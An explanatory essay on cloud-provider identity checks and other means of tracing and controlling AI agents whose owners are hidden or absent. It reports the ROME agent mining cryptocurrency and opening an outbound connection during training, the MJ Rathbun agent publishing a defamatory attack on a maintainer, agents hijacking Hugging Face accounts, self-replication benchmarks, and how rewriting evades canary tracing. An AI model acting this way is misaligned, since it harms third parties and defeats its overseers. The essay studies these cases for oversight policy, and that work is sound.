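The victim of a runaway agent may not know which company to call, but the agent has to run on somebody's computers. Few AI companies own enough of them, so most rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A provider knows which account is using each machine and can turn the machine off. Governments have therefore considered making providers check their customers the way banks do. Those governments had hostile states and hackers in mind, and gave little thought to innocent customers or accounts with no person behind them.

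### The scheme Egan and Heim proposed

The most detailed design came from two policy researchers, Egan and Heim (2023). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they asked the US government to require companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to identify their customers. They worried that Chinese military bodies could rent chips that American export controls stopped them from buying, and that any developer could train a dangerous model without the government knowing.

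Egan and Heim's scheme would set a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer has paid for. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at the customer's data. The initial threshold would be roughly the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated 50 million dollars. Only a handful of models would have reached it at the time. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing.

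Providers would keep a running total of each customer's computing use and get warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. At the threshold, they would cut off any customer who had not completed the identity check. Egan and Heim expected few customers to cross it unexpectedly, since nearly all use either far less computing than that or far more, and anyone ordering that much normally has to negotiate with a sales team.

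For a customer above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identity details of its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would compare these with government registers, ask what the computing was for, and keep a record of what it supplied or refused. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because they had close ties to a country of concern, could not explain their funding, or wanted far more computing than the leading models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service. Companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology, would also need a licence for above-threshold computing.

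A cloud provider can close a customer's account at any time, whereas a chip seller can't take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country. But the provider would still know little about what its customers were doing. Customers can give a false purpose, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents the provider from looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim wanted to preserve that privacy and rely on signs such as how many chips a customer rents and how they are connected, which tend to differ between training a model and running one.

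### What the US government has adopted

The Commerce Department was already working on a broader and shallower check. In January 2021 President Trump ordered it to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, and in October 2023 President Biden told it to add reports on foreign customers who train powerful AI models. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department responsible for export controls, published the resulting proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It explained that hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may keep no identity records for investigators to demand.

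The proposal had no minimum size. Under it, American providers would have to verify every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also ban or restrict accounts linked to a foreign hacker or to a country from which many hackers operate. Providers with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption. Companies that commented on an earlier notice reported no standard practice, although most providers asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters doubted any such rule would work, because experienced hackers would avoid the checks.

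No final version of the rule is known. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021, but the Commerce Department has not completed those either.

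Because the department had not treated cloud computing as an export, a Chinese company could lawfully rent abroad a chip that it could not buy. Congress tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. The bill passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that it would cover someone who was merely negligent about whether a foreign person was using the item remotely. In July the bill was waiting for a vote in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled, and it was still a proposal in mid-November. In December, leaders in Congress agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence legislation,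 and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

The Commerce Department had by then acted without it. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a supplier to obtain a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of the checks that foreign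 data centres run on their customers. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit, because an opponent could quote two of the bureau's earlier positions. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such sales.

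| | Who must check | Whom they check | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Providers of large-scale computing | All customers above the threshold | Roughly the computing that trained GPT-4 | Proposal |
| Commerce Department, 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers | None | Proposed, not finalised |
| Commerce Department, 2026 | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Companies from restricted countries, including through intermediaries | About 750 H100 chips | In force |

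Some AI developers have introduced identity checks that no law requires. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations that want access to some of its most capable models to verify themselves with a person's government-issued identity document. This makes it harder to open thousands of accounts, but a thief using a stolen access code still appears to be the verified customer. If a downloadable model runs on a rented server, the cloud provider may be the only business with a record of who is using it.

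### A sanctioned developer behind a front company

Suppose a Chinese developer on the Entity List wants 2,000 H100 chips to train a model. It sets up a company in a third country to rent them from a data centre there. The order is more than two and a half times the November threshold. The company gives the data centre a registration certificate and lists of its directors and owners. If the list of owners is truthful, it leads to the Chinese parent, and the deal needs a licence. If it is false, the data centre sees what looks like an ordinary, well-funded foreign start-up.

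The check is therefore only as good as the ownership records behind it. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule would help by requiring companies, from January 2024, to tell the government who ultimately owned them. In 2025 the Trump administration removed 99.8 per cent of that rule's compliance burden, according to American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026). American providers now have much less to compare a customer's answers with. Another rule would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to firms at least half owned by a listed company, but the department suspended it for a year in November 2025. It was due to return on 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

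The November rule deals with front companies more directly, because it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it also covers a customer who trains models for a restricted company, so the developer could not have the front company train the model and hand it over. If the data centre won't identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" in these rules includes being aware of a high probability of such use, so a supplier gains nothing by not asking.

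These provisions work by threatening the supplier and the data centre, which, like the companies that host hackers' servers, are easier to punish than the culprit. Banking suggests that such a threat has to be credible. The United States began requiring banks to report large cash transactions in the early 1970s, but for more than a decade regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined 500,000 dollars in 1985. Egan and Heim, who describe this history, add that customers also became more evasive.

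### An honest company whose agent mines cryptocurrency

The front company's owners know what they are doing, but the researchers who trained the AI agent ROME did not expect what it did. The researchers, who were affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built ROME to carry out long tasks by writing code and using software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical paper, reports that during training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, ROME used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, doing calculations that some digital currencies reward with new coins. It also opened a connection from a machine on Alibaba's cloud to an outside address. Such a connection gets past filters that only examine incoming traffic because it starts from the inside, and someone outside could use it to control the machine.

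The researchers learned of this from "production-grade security telemetry", the monitoring data a live computing service collects to detect intrusions. They had seen no earlier sign of it in their training curves, the graphs that show how well a model is learning. They then read the model's logs and found that the agent had itself started the tool calls and run the code behind the suspicious network activity. They describe the behaviour as spontaneous and unauthorised. The team is the only source for this evidence, but it had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own system.

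An identity check would have found nothing wrong. The customer was a real research team training an AI model, as it would have told the provider, and its members would not have appeared on any list of criminals. An American provider applying the November rule might have needed a licence to serve an Alibaba affiliate, but only because Alibaba's headquarters are in China. The provider would not have needed one to serve a Californian company with the same agent. A threat of prosecution would have added little, because the researchers already wanted to prevent the mining, which used their computing time and exposed them to legal trouble.

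Egan and Heim's method of monitoring would probably have missed it as well, because they would count chip-hours and the agent used chips that the team already had. Suppose a team rents 1,000 chips and its agent secretly takes 10 per cent of their working time. The provider still bills for 1,000 chips running 24 hours a day. The team's training takes about 11 per cent longer, which the team could easily put down to ordinary delays. ROME was detected through its network activity, which a count of chip-hours doesn't include. Egan and Heim did suggest that researchers study network traffic patterns, but to tell training from everyday use.

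If the provider's own staff had spotted the strange traffic, they could at least have used the verified account to find someone to call and ask which machines were safe to stop.

### An agent that rents computing for itself

An ownerless agent, one that no person or organisation controls, has nobody for the provider to call. Egan and Heim considered this case in a footnote, imagining a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, for example to copy itself. They wanted providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An agent that applied in its own right would fail this check because it has no company registration, home address or date of birth.

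An ownerless agent could also use somebody else's login, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and would then look to the provider like the account's owner. An agent whose owner has died would be even harder to notice, because the provider would have a verified customer on file and would keep receiving payments until the money ran out.

The threshold creates a bigger problem, because an agent can keep running without training a new model. Suppose it rents one server with eight H100 chips at 20 dollars an hour. It would need about 285 years to spend 50 million dollars, the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The server also has only about 1 per cent of the computing power that triggers the November rule. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes running models, so it would never require this customer to show identification. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered small accounts,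 but only those of foreign customers, and an ownerless agent has no nationality.

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how well AI agents could replicate themselves. They split self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing, copying the model's own files out of its developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and staying there. They tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 groups, and in 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. The models could rent machines from cloud providers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat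 of self-replication.

Those scores were generous because they measured the chance that a model would succeed at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 6.7 per cent of attempts would score 50 per cent. A failed attempt has no consequences in a test, but a real provider may notice several failed applications and block the account.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The institute cautioned that the tests took place in simplified, controlled settings and that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. One reason is that an agent would have to get through every stage. With a 60 per cent chance at each of five stages, it would complete all five less than 8 per cent of the time. Retrying would improve its chances but leave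 more traces.

More capable models have come out since, so the 60 per cent figure is probably out of date, and models' difficulty with identity checks in early 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept going for days, but they were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from renting servers to keep themselves running. Identity checks may still slow an ownerless agent down, but a provider that relies on agents failing them will have to keep making them harder, including for its human customers.

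### Controls on the account

The scheme's checks on who the customer is work best when the customer is the culprit. Screening against sanctions lists, tracing owners and reporting high-risk profiles could help to expose the front company. These checks would not have flagged a Californian company with an agent like ROME, nor would they flag an agent using a dead person's account. Providers can also monitor and limit the account itself, and those controls work much the same way whoever is behind it.

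Usage monitoring has to measure the right thing. Chip-hours show when a customer suddenly rents ten times as many machines, and traffic records show when a machine contacts an address it has no reason to contact. Detecting ROME's activity required traffic records. Chip-hours might reveal an ownerless agent copying itself, if the copies ran on the same account. Somebody also has to act on the warning, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

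A spending limit works even when nobody is watching. Suppose a company expects its agent to use 1,000 dollars of computing a day and sets a daily limit of 1,500 dollars. If the agent starts renting extra machines and its costs rise to 10,000 dollars a day, the service stops after 500 dollars of unplanned spending. Without the limit, a company that looked only at its monthly bill could lose 270,000 dollars before noticing. A spending limit would not have stopped ROME, whose mining used chips the team had already paid for.

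A provider could set its own limits on new accounts. For example, it might require an identity check from anyone who spends more than 1,000 dollars a month. Most students and hobbyists would never reach that limit, but the ownerless agent, on its server at 20 dollars an hour, would reach it after 50 hours and then need to prove that it was a person or a company. The agent could try to open more accounts, so the provider would also have to look for several accounts that behave like one customer. Egan and Heim think many providers already do this to enforce their terms of service.

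Shutting off the account is the strongest control, but any copies of the agent running elsewhere would continue. Egan and Heim recommend that providers share information about customers who evade the rules, though competition law may restrict this. They note that US authorities have said companies may properly share information about cyber threats. If an agent has no owner, sharing customer names would be useless, but sharing technical traces, such as the addresses the agent contacts, could help other providers find its copies. Attaching identifiers to agents, as some have proposed, would add another kind of trace.

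An early shut-off can also hurt an innocent customer. A faulty agent may run on the same machine as the customer's online shop, and closing the account would close the shop too. Providers can reduce the damage by first blocking outgoing connections, which stops the agent from attacking other people's systems but keeps its files and records intact for investigators. That would have ended ROME's connection to the outside address while the researchers worked out what had happened.

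### Privacy and cost

When the customer is innocent, the most helpful monitoring is more intrusive than what Egan and Heim proposed. A provider learns little from counting chip-hours beyond what it needs for billing, but it may learn from network traffic whom its customers deal with and when they work. Alibaba's researchers were monitoring their own experiment, and a rival company might not want a cloud provider to monitor its experiments in the same way. As a compromise, the provider could examine only the destination and volume of traffic, which it has to handle anyway to deliver it, and not the contents. Customers could also do the closer monitoring themselves, though that would not help with an agent that has no owner.

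Identity checks raise a different privacy concern, because the provider must collect and keep personal documents that hackers could steal and governments could demand. Commenters wanted the Commerce Department's plans to comply with European and Californian privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, worried that foreign customers would see the rule as US government interference. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) also argued that the government had published too little evidence that the rule was needed or would work, almost ten years after first declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks. That criticism applies more to the identity checks than to usage limits, whose value doesn't depend on how many hackers use American servers.

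Customer checks can become expensive, as they have for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent 40.7 billion dollars complying with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and 274.1 billion worldwide. They expected their own scheme to be much cheaper because it would apply to only a few customers of a few very large companies. But the high threshold that keeps costs down also excludes an ownerless agent running on a single server.

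According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the department's 2024 proposal for wider customer checks included internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's checking programme, and heavy civil and criminal penalties. Its definition of a provider was broad enough to include services that only relay internet traffic or look up web addresses. Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers based in other countries. If they did, American authorities could no longer monitor the customers they most wanted to watch, which is why Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt the same rules.

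Limits on accounts are easier to impose, because providers already measure usage for billing and can already suspend customers who don't pay. The main drawback would be mistakes. A research group whose bill rises tenfold in the week before a deadline looks much like a company whose agent has started renting machines for itself. If the provider cannot reach anyone in the group quickly, it has to risk either interrupting honest work or letting an agent continue.

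## Agents whose owner cannot be found

In February 2026 an AI agent published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts about the incident, explains that poor AI-written contributions had been straining projects like his. The maintainers therefore accept new code only with the involvement of a human who can show that they understand it.

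The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone set up an agent on their own computer. It had offered a small speed improvement, a task the maintainers had set aside for beginners. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviewed the exchange that week, also thought the code was clearly AI-generated. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent searched the web for information about him and wrote that he was insecure, prejudiced and protecting his territory, presenting invented details as fact. It later posted an apology but left the attack online, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side.

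Shambaugh could see the agent's account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, as well as its blog and every change it proposed. None of these gave him a person's name. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, asked only for an unverified account on X. No AI company was running the agent, so none could switch it off. Shambaugh asked whoever had set it up to contact him, anonymously if they liked. To keep out impostors, he asked them to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

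### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reprinted much of the statement. The operator gave the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. Afterwards the operator told the agent only that it "should act more professional", and the agent kept running for six more days.

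The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", encouraged strong opinions, and told it not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it. It also told the agent not to leak private information or be an "asshole". Nothing in it suggested attacking anyone, and Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when two of its more combative lines had appeared.

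Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. The agent had researched and published posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have, and it had been active day and night for 59 hours. Its apology also doesn't fit how a prankster would behave. But nobody can verify the operator's statement, and the operator had good reason to play down their role.

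Even if the operator told the truth, a threat of punishment could have influenced some of their choices, such as letting the agent publish without review, which a court might have found careless. But Shambaugh didn't know whom to sue, and he didn't publish the clues he had found about the operator's location because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon went inactive. His main remedy was to write his own version of events, which took him hours on the day of the attack. He already understood how such agents worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers, and he doubted that the next thousand victims would be as prepared.

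### Searching the vendor's records

*Who Owns This Agent?* traces the difficulty of finding an agent's owner to evidence that is split between two parties. A victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it. The vendor, the company that hosts the AI model, can see the account and everything the agent sends to the model, but not what the agent then does to other people. The paper notes that investigators can usually solve a single case by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, so Shambaugh was probably too pessimistic when he called it impossible to find whose computer an agent is running on. But investigators cannot repeat this work for thousands of agents.

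The researchers propose a shortcut, which is to plant a "canary", a distinctive signal, where the agent will read it. Suppose GitHub's abuse team had replied to MJ Rathbun with a made-up reference code. The agent would have passed the reply to its model, leaving the code in the model vendor's records. The abuse team would have sent the vendor the code and the approximate time, and the vendor would have searched its records from that period and found the account. It could then have warned the customer, suspended the account, or given the customer's details to the authorities under a court order. Watermarks, which hide a signal in the text a model produces, can at best identify the model and not the customer, because all of a vendor's customers share the same model.

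In tests where the operator made no attempt to hide, the vendor recovered every code the researchers had planted, both in conversations and in simulated websites that agents were trying to hack. A code must reach the model to work, but web agents often strip or summarise a page first. Codes in visible text and file names got through more often than codes in hidden parts of the page.

A malicious operator can defeat simple codes by having another program rewrite everything before it reaches the model. The researchers therefore also tested signals carried by meaning. In a phone call, for example, the investigator might combine a particular mood, topic and way of speaking. The researchers drew five such properties at random from a longer list, and the vendor's software reported a match if it found at least three of the five in a conversation, or at least four in the other settings. The table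 gives the percentage of sessions that matched.

| Setting | Marked sessions | Unmarked sessions (false matches) | Marked, after general paraphrasing | Marked, after rewriting aimed at the listed properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4 | 1.5 | 83.1 | 19.2 |
| Web pages | 96.9 | 10.6 | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4 | 3.6 | 92.9 | 71.4 |

Someone who knows the list of properties can evade the search in most conversations by rewriting them, but the rewriting destroys some of the information the agent needs. In a separate test with nine planted properties, it removed 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers. In another, it cut the share of hacking challenges that the agent solved from 39 to 17 per cent. The researchers did not measure how much damage an operator would have to accept to get the low figure of 19.2 per cent.

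False matches are a bigger obstacle than they appear in the table. If a vendor had 10,000 conversations at the relevant time, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 innocent sessions alongside the right one. A stricter search, requiring six of nine properties, cut false matches to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 sessions, but missed a fifth of the marked sessions. The researchers want the vendor's staff to review a ranked list before anyone takes action.

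The conversations in these tests were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to find. More seriously, the method does not work for an agent whose model runs on the operator's own computer. It also relies on vendors to keep records and cooperate. An investigator tracing MJ Rathbun would have had to ask several vendors, since the agent switched between their models. The method also works only while the agent is still reading something, so it cannot trace one that has already finished.

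Researchers can sometimes recognise an agent by its behaviour instead. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May. A threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched what he knew of those agents "to a tee". He could make that comparison because OpenAI had run many similar agents and published a report on them. No such record exists for an agent that a hobbyist set up last week.

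### Identifiers and thin identity

Tracing would be much easier if agents carried identifiers from the start. *How to Count AIs* calls a link from an agent's action to the human or company answerable for it "thin identity", and compares it to banks' know-your-customer rules. The paper imagines this link breaking in 2030, after a user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out cheap downloadable agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the downloadable agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the AI that approved the connection.

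*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that other parties can look up. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. The operator would register the agent with an independent registry, which would record the person or company behind it and issue a pseudonymous identifier. A website would see the identifier but not the name. If the agent caused harm, the victim could ask the registry to trace it. The registry or a neutral third party could withhold the most sensitive details until a court ordered their release.

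The amount of checking would depend on the stakes. A website could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for a profile listing the agent's underlying model, its owner and what the owner has authorised it to do. People likewise show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop. The registry would also have to record which agents descend from which, because operators can copy, split and merge them.

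The scheme depends on operators registering their agents. MJ Rathbun's operator went to some trouble to stay anonymous and probably wouldn't have registered the agent voluntarily. *How to Count AIs* argues that too few operators will register voluntarily and that the law will have to require it. A thief can also steal an identifier, just as the agents in the Hugging Face attack stole login tokens. The registry can cancel a stolen identifier once somebody notices the theft.

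Privacy is another difficulty. Hadfield and colleagues warn that central registries could expose sensitive information about agents and their owners, and that ordinary people may have to keep proving that they are not AI agents. Their design uses "pairwise" identifiers. In existing login systems, this means that each website sees a different identifier for the same user, which stops websites from combining their records to track a customer. But a website that has had trouble with an agent can't warn others by publishing the agent's identifier, so the warning would have to go through the registry.

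### "Know your agent" checks in banking and payments

Banks have a head start because they already know who their customers are. In an opinion piece, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Zor Gorelov of the Klaros Group, a financial services firm, argues that banks should extend their checks to the AI agents that customers use. He wants banks to verify an agent's origin and owner, record what the customer has allowed it to do, assess its risks before giving it access, and monitor it afterwards.

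Gorelov gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to move anything above 2,000 dollars from her current account into savings every day. Fraud-detection systems look for departures from normal human behaviour, so they may flag these harmless transfers. If the bank knows that the customer authorised an agent to make transfers between her own accounts, it can let them through and stop a payment to a stranger, whether a criminal has taken over the agent or the agent has made a mistake. Gorelov thinks banks may not be liable under current American rules for errors by an agent that the customer authorised, so stopping the payment may also save her from bearing the loss.

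Hadfield and colleagues would also limit the kinds of transactions agents can make and set up procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They recognise that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. As a partial answer, they suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly asks for them. A company can do this for models it hosts, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to accept them.

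### Why a bad record needs a lasting name

Shambaugh's story also includes a case in which concern for reputation led to a correction. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed to him quotations that he had never written or spoken. He guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations, and that it made them up because his blog blocks AI agents from reading it. The site withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations were AI fabrications, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as the correct process. The publication depends on its readers' trust, and more than 1,300 comments made clear that readers blamed it. The agent, by contrast, he said, is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated."

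Suppose an online marketplace lets people use AI agents to sell small programming jobs. An honest job earns the operator 10 dollars. If the agent takes payment in advance and delivers nothing, the operator earns 50 dollars, but the buyer posts a warning and nobody hires that account again. An operator who can have only one account and expects another 100 jobs would lose 1,000 dollars of future earnings for an extra 40 now. If new accounts are free, the operator can avoid that loss by opening another one after each warning. Cheating on 100 jobs this way earns 5,000 dollars, five times what honest work would.

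Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick made the general argument in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When anyone can take a new name for free, people with bad records return as newcomers, so everyone has reason to distrust newcomers, including the honest ones. Until a new account has completed ten jobs, buyers in the marketplace might pay it only on delivery and at a price that leaves 5 dollars of profit. Each fresh start then costs the operator 50 dollars, more than the 40 gained by cheating, but each honest newcomer also loses 50 dollars.

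Copying makes this protection much weaker. An operator with a hundred copies of an agent can have them hire one another. If the marketplace charges 10 cents a job, ten sham jobs give a new account a perfect record for 1 dollar, and the operator can then use it to cheat a real buyer out of 50 dollars. Waiting periods don't help much, because the operator can open hundreds of accounts now and use them months later. Human fraudsters do these things too, but they need accomplices or a lot of time.

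Even an honestly earned record can mislead, because an operator can change an agent's model or instructions without changing its name. An agent like MJ Rathbun may change its own instructions without anybody deciding that it should. When an operator deletes an agent, its bad record no longer affects anybody. The record would have to follow the operator instead, which a registry could arrange if it knew which accounts belonged to the same person. Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar system, in which a trusted intermediary would give each person a single pseudonym that they could not replace.

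### Credit records and deposits

Several proposals would tie records or money to an agent even when its owner is unknown. P. A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, notes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, and that it knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to a company. Lopez also discusses the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched that month to let people verify who is behind an agent, much as the internet's naming system helps them do for websites. Lopez argues that neither lawsuits nor such a service would cover an agent that belongs to nobody, and calls for a credit system for AI.

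The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* compares reputation tracking for AI agents to the credit ratings that determine whether people can borrow money. The institute is building its own reputation tracker, RNWY, so it has a stake in the idea. It also proposes holding companies liable if they supply computing power to malicious AI systems. This may be the more practical proposal, because it gives an identifiable business a reason to check an agent's record before renting it a server.

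A credit record has the same weakness as any other rating if an agent can easily get a new one. Lenders can refuse people with no credit history, but a marketplace that refused every new agent could not admit honest ones. Rivals could also damage an agent's record with false complaints, which are as easy to produce as fake praise. Someone would have to judge disputes without evidence from the agent's absent owner.

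Deposits avoid some of these problems. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes three levels of registration. The lowest gives the agent a unique identifier, the middle one adds legal protections to encourage people to register, and the highest requires a surety bond, a guarantee of payment if the agent causes a loss. In the marketplace example, suppose each account must leave a deposit that it forfeits after a proven fraud. If half of the defrauded buyers can prove their claims, a deposit above 80 dollars makes the expected loss larger than the 40 dollars gained. If only a quarter can, the deposit has to exceed 160 dollars.

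Copies cannot avoid this cost, since a hundred accounts would need a hundred deposits, or 16,000 dollars at that rate. The money can also compensate a victim even if nobody finds the owner. But 160 dollars would cover little of the harm from a hospital's cancelled operations, and a deposit large enough to cover it would shut out most students and volunteers. Deposits also work poorly for harms like the one Shambaugh suffered, because such harms are hard to price and the agent was not trying to make money.

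It is an open question whether an agent with no owner would behave better if it had money to lose. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* explores that possibility as a test, without recommending it. If the agent would not behave better, a deposit would still pay the victim but would deter only operators.

### What a victim can do without a name

A platform can remove harmful material without knowing who posted it. MJ Rathbun made its code requests, comments and blog posts through GitHub, so one company could take down the attack and suspend the account. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of the incident. A platform can hide a post and still keep a copy for investigators. Removal works less well when the agent publishes on its own server or when other websites have already repeated the claims.

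Limits on how fast an account can act reduce the harm an agent does before anyone notices. Shambaugh worried about one person with a hundred agents defaming thousands of people. A limit of three posts a day per account would still let those agents publish 300 a day. A project can do better by limiting what it receives. If matplotlib considered at most ten requests a day from accounts with no accepted work, its maintainers would have the same number to review from ten thousand agents as from a hundred. But genuine beginners would have to wait in the same queue, and the maintainers might never reach them.

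Websites can also refuse agents that carry no identifier. They would not need to find out whose agent it was, and operators would have a reason to register. Because an agent could claim to be human, a website would have to ask some real people for proof, which would make sense only for actions that can hurt others. matplotlib's rule is a mild version of this. It kept out MJ Rathbun's code without anyone knowing who ran the agent, though it could not prevent the retaliation.

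Refusing every unidentified agent can backfire. Shambaugh guesses that his blog's block on AI agents led a chatbot to make up quotes from him because it couldn't read his posts. He spent some time trying to turn the block off. Letting unidentified agents read, and stopping them only when they try to post, buy or change something, would avoid this problem.

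## Proposals to sanction the AI system itself

A deposit can compensate a victim even when nobody finds the agent's owner. Some legal scholars would go further and let AI agents control property that a court could confiscate. They expect the agents to avoid causing harm to keep the property, much as a company does. This would matter most when the threat of punishment does not deter the owner, who may have died, live abroad, have no money, or have been unable to foresee what the agent did even with care.

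The most developed proposal comes from *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They want the law to recognise a new kind of entity called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp.

### A company run by AI agents

People would own an A-corp and AI agents would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once a public registry had recorded it.

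A court decides what an ordinary company has done by asking which people acted for it and who gave them authority. This is hard with agents that copy themselves and disappear. An A-corp would instead have a cryptographic key, a secret code that produces signatures others can check. An agent holding the main key could spend all the A-corp's money and issue limited keys, called tokens, to other agents. In the internet example, one copy of the assistant might receive a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another a token to spend up to 100 dollars. A bank would check the token before making a payment.

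If an agent used a valid token to do something illegal, the A-corp would be liable and could not argue that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Because the A-corp would have legal duties, this would avoid the obstacle to suing OpenAI as an employer, which is that AI agents have no such duties to breach.

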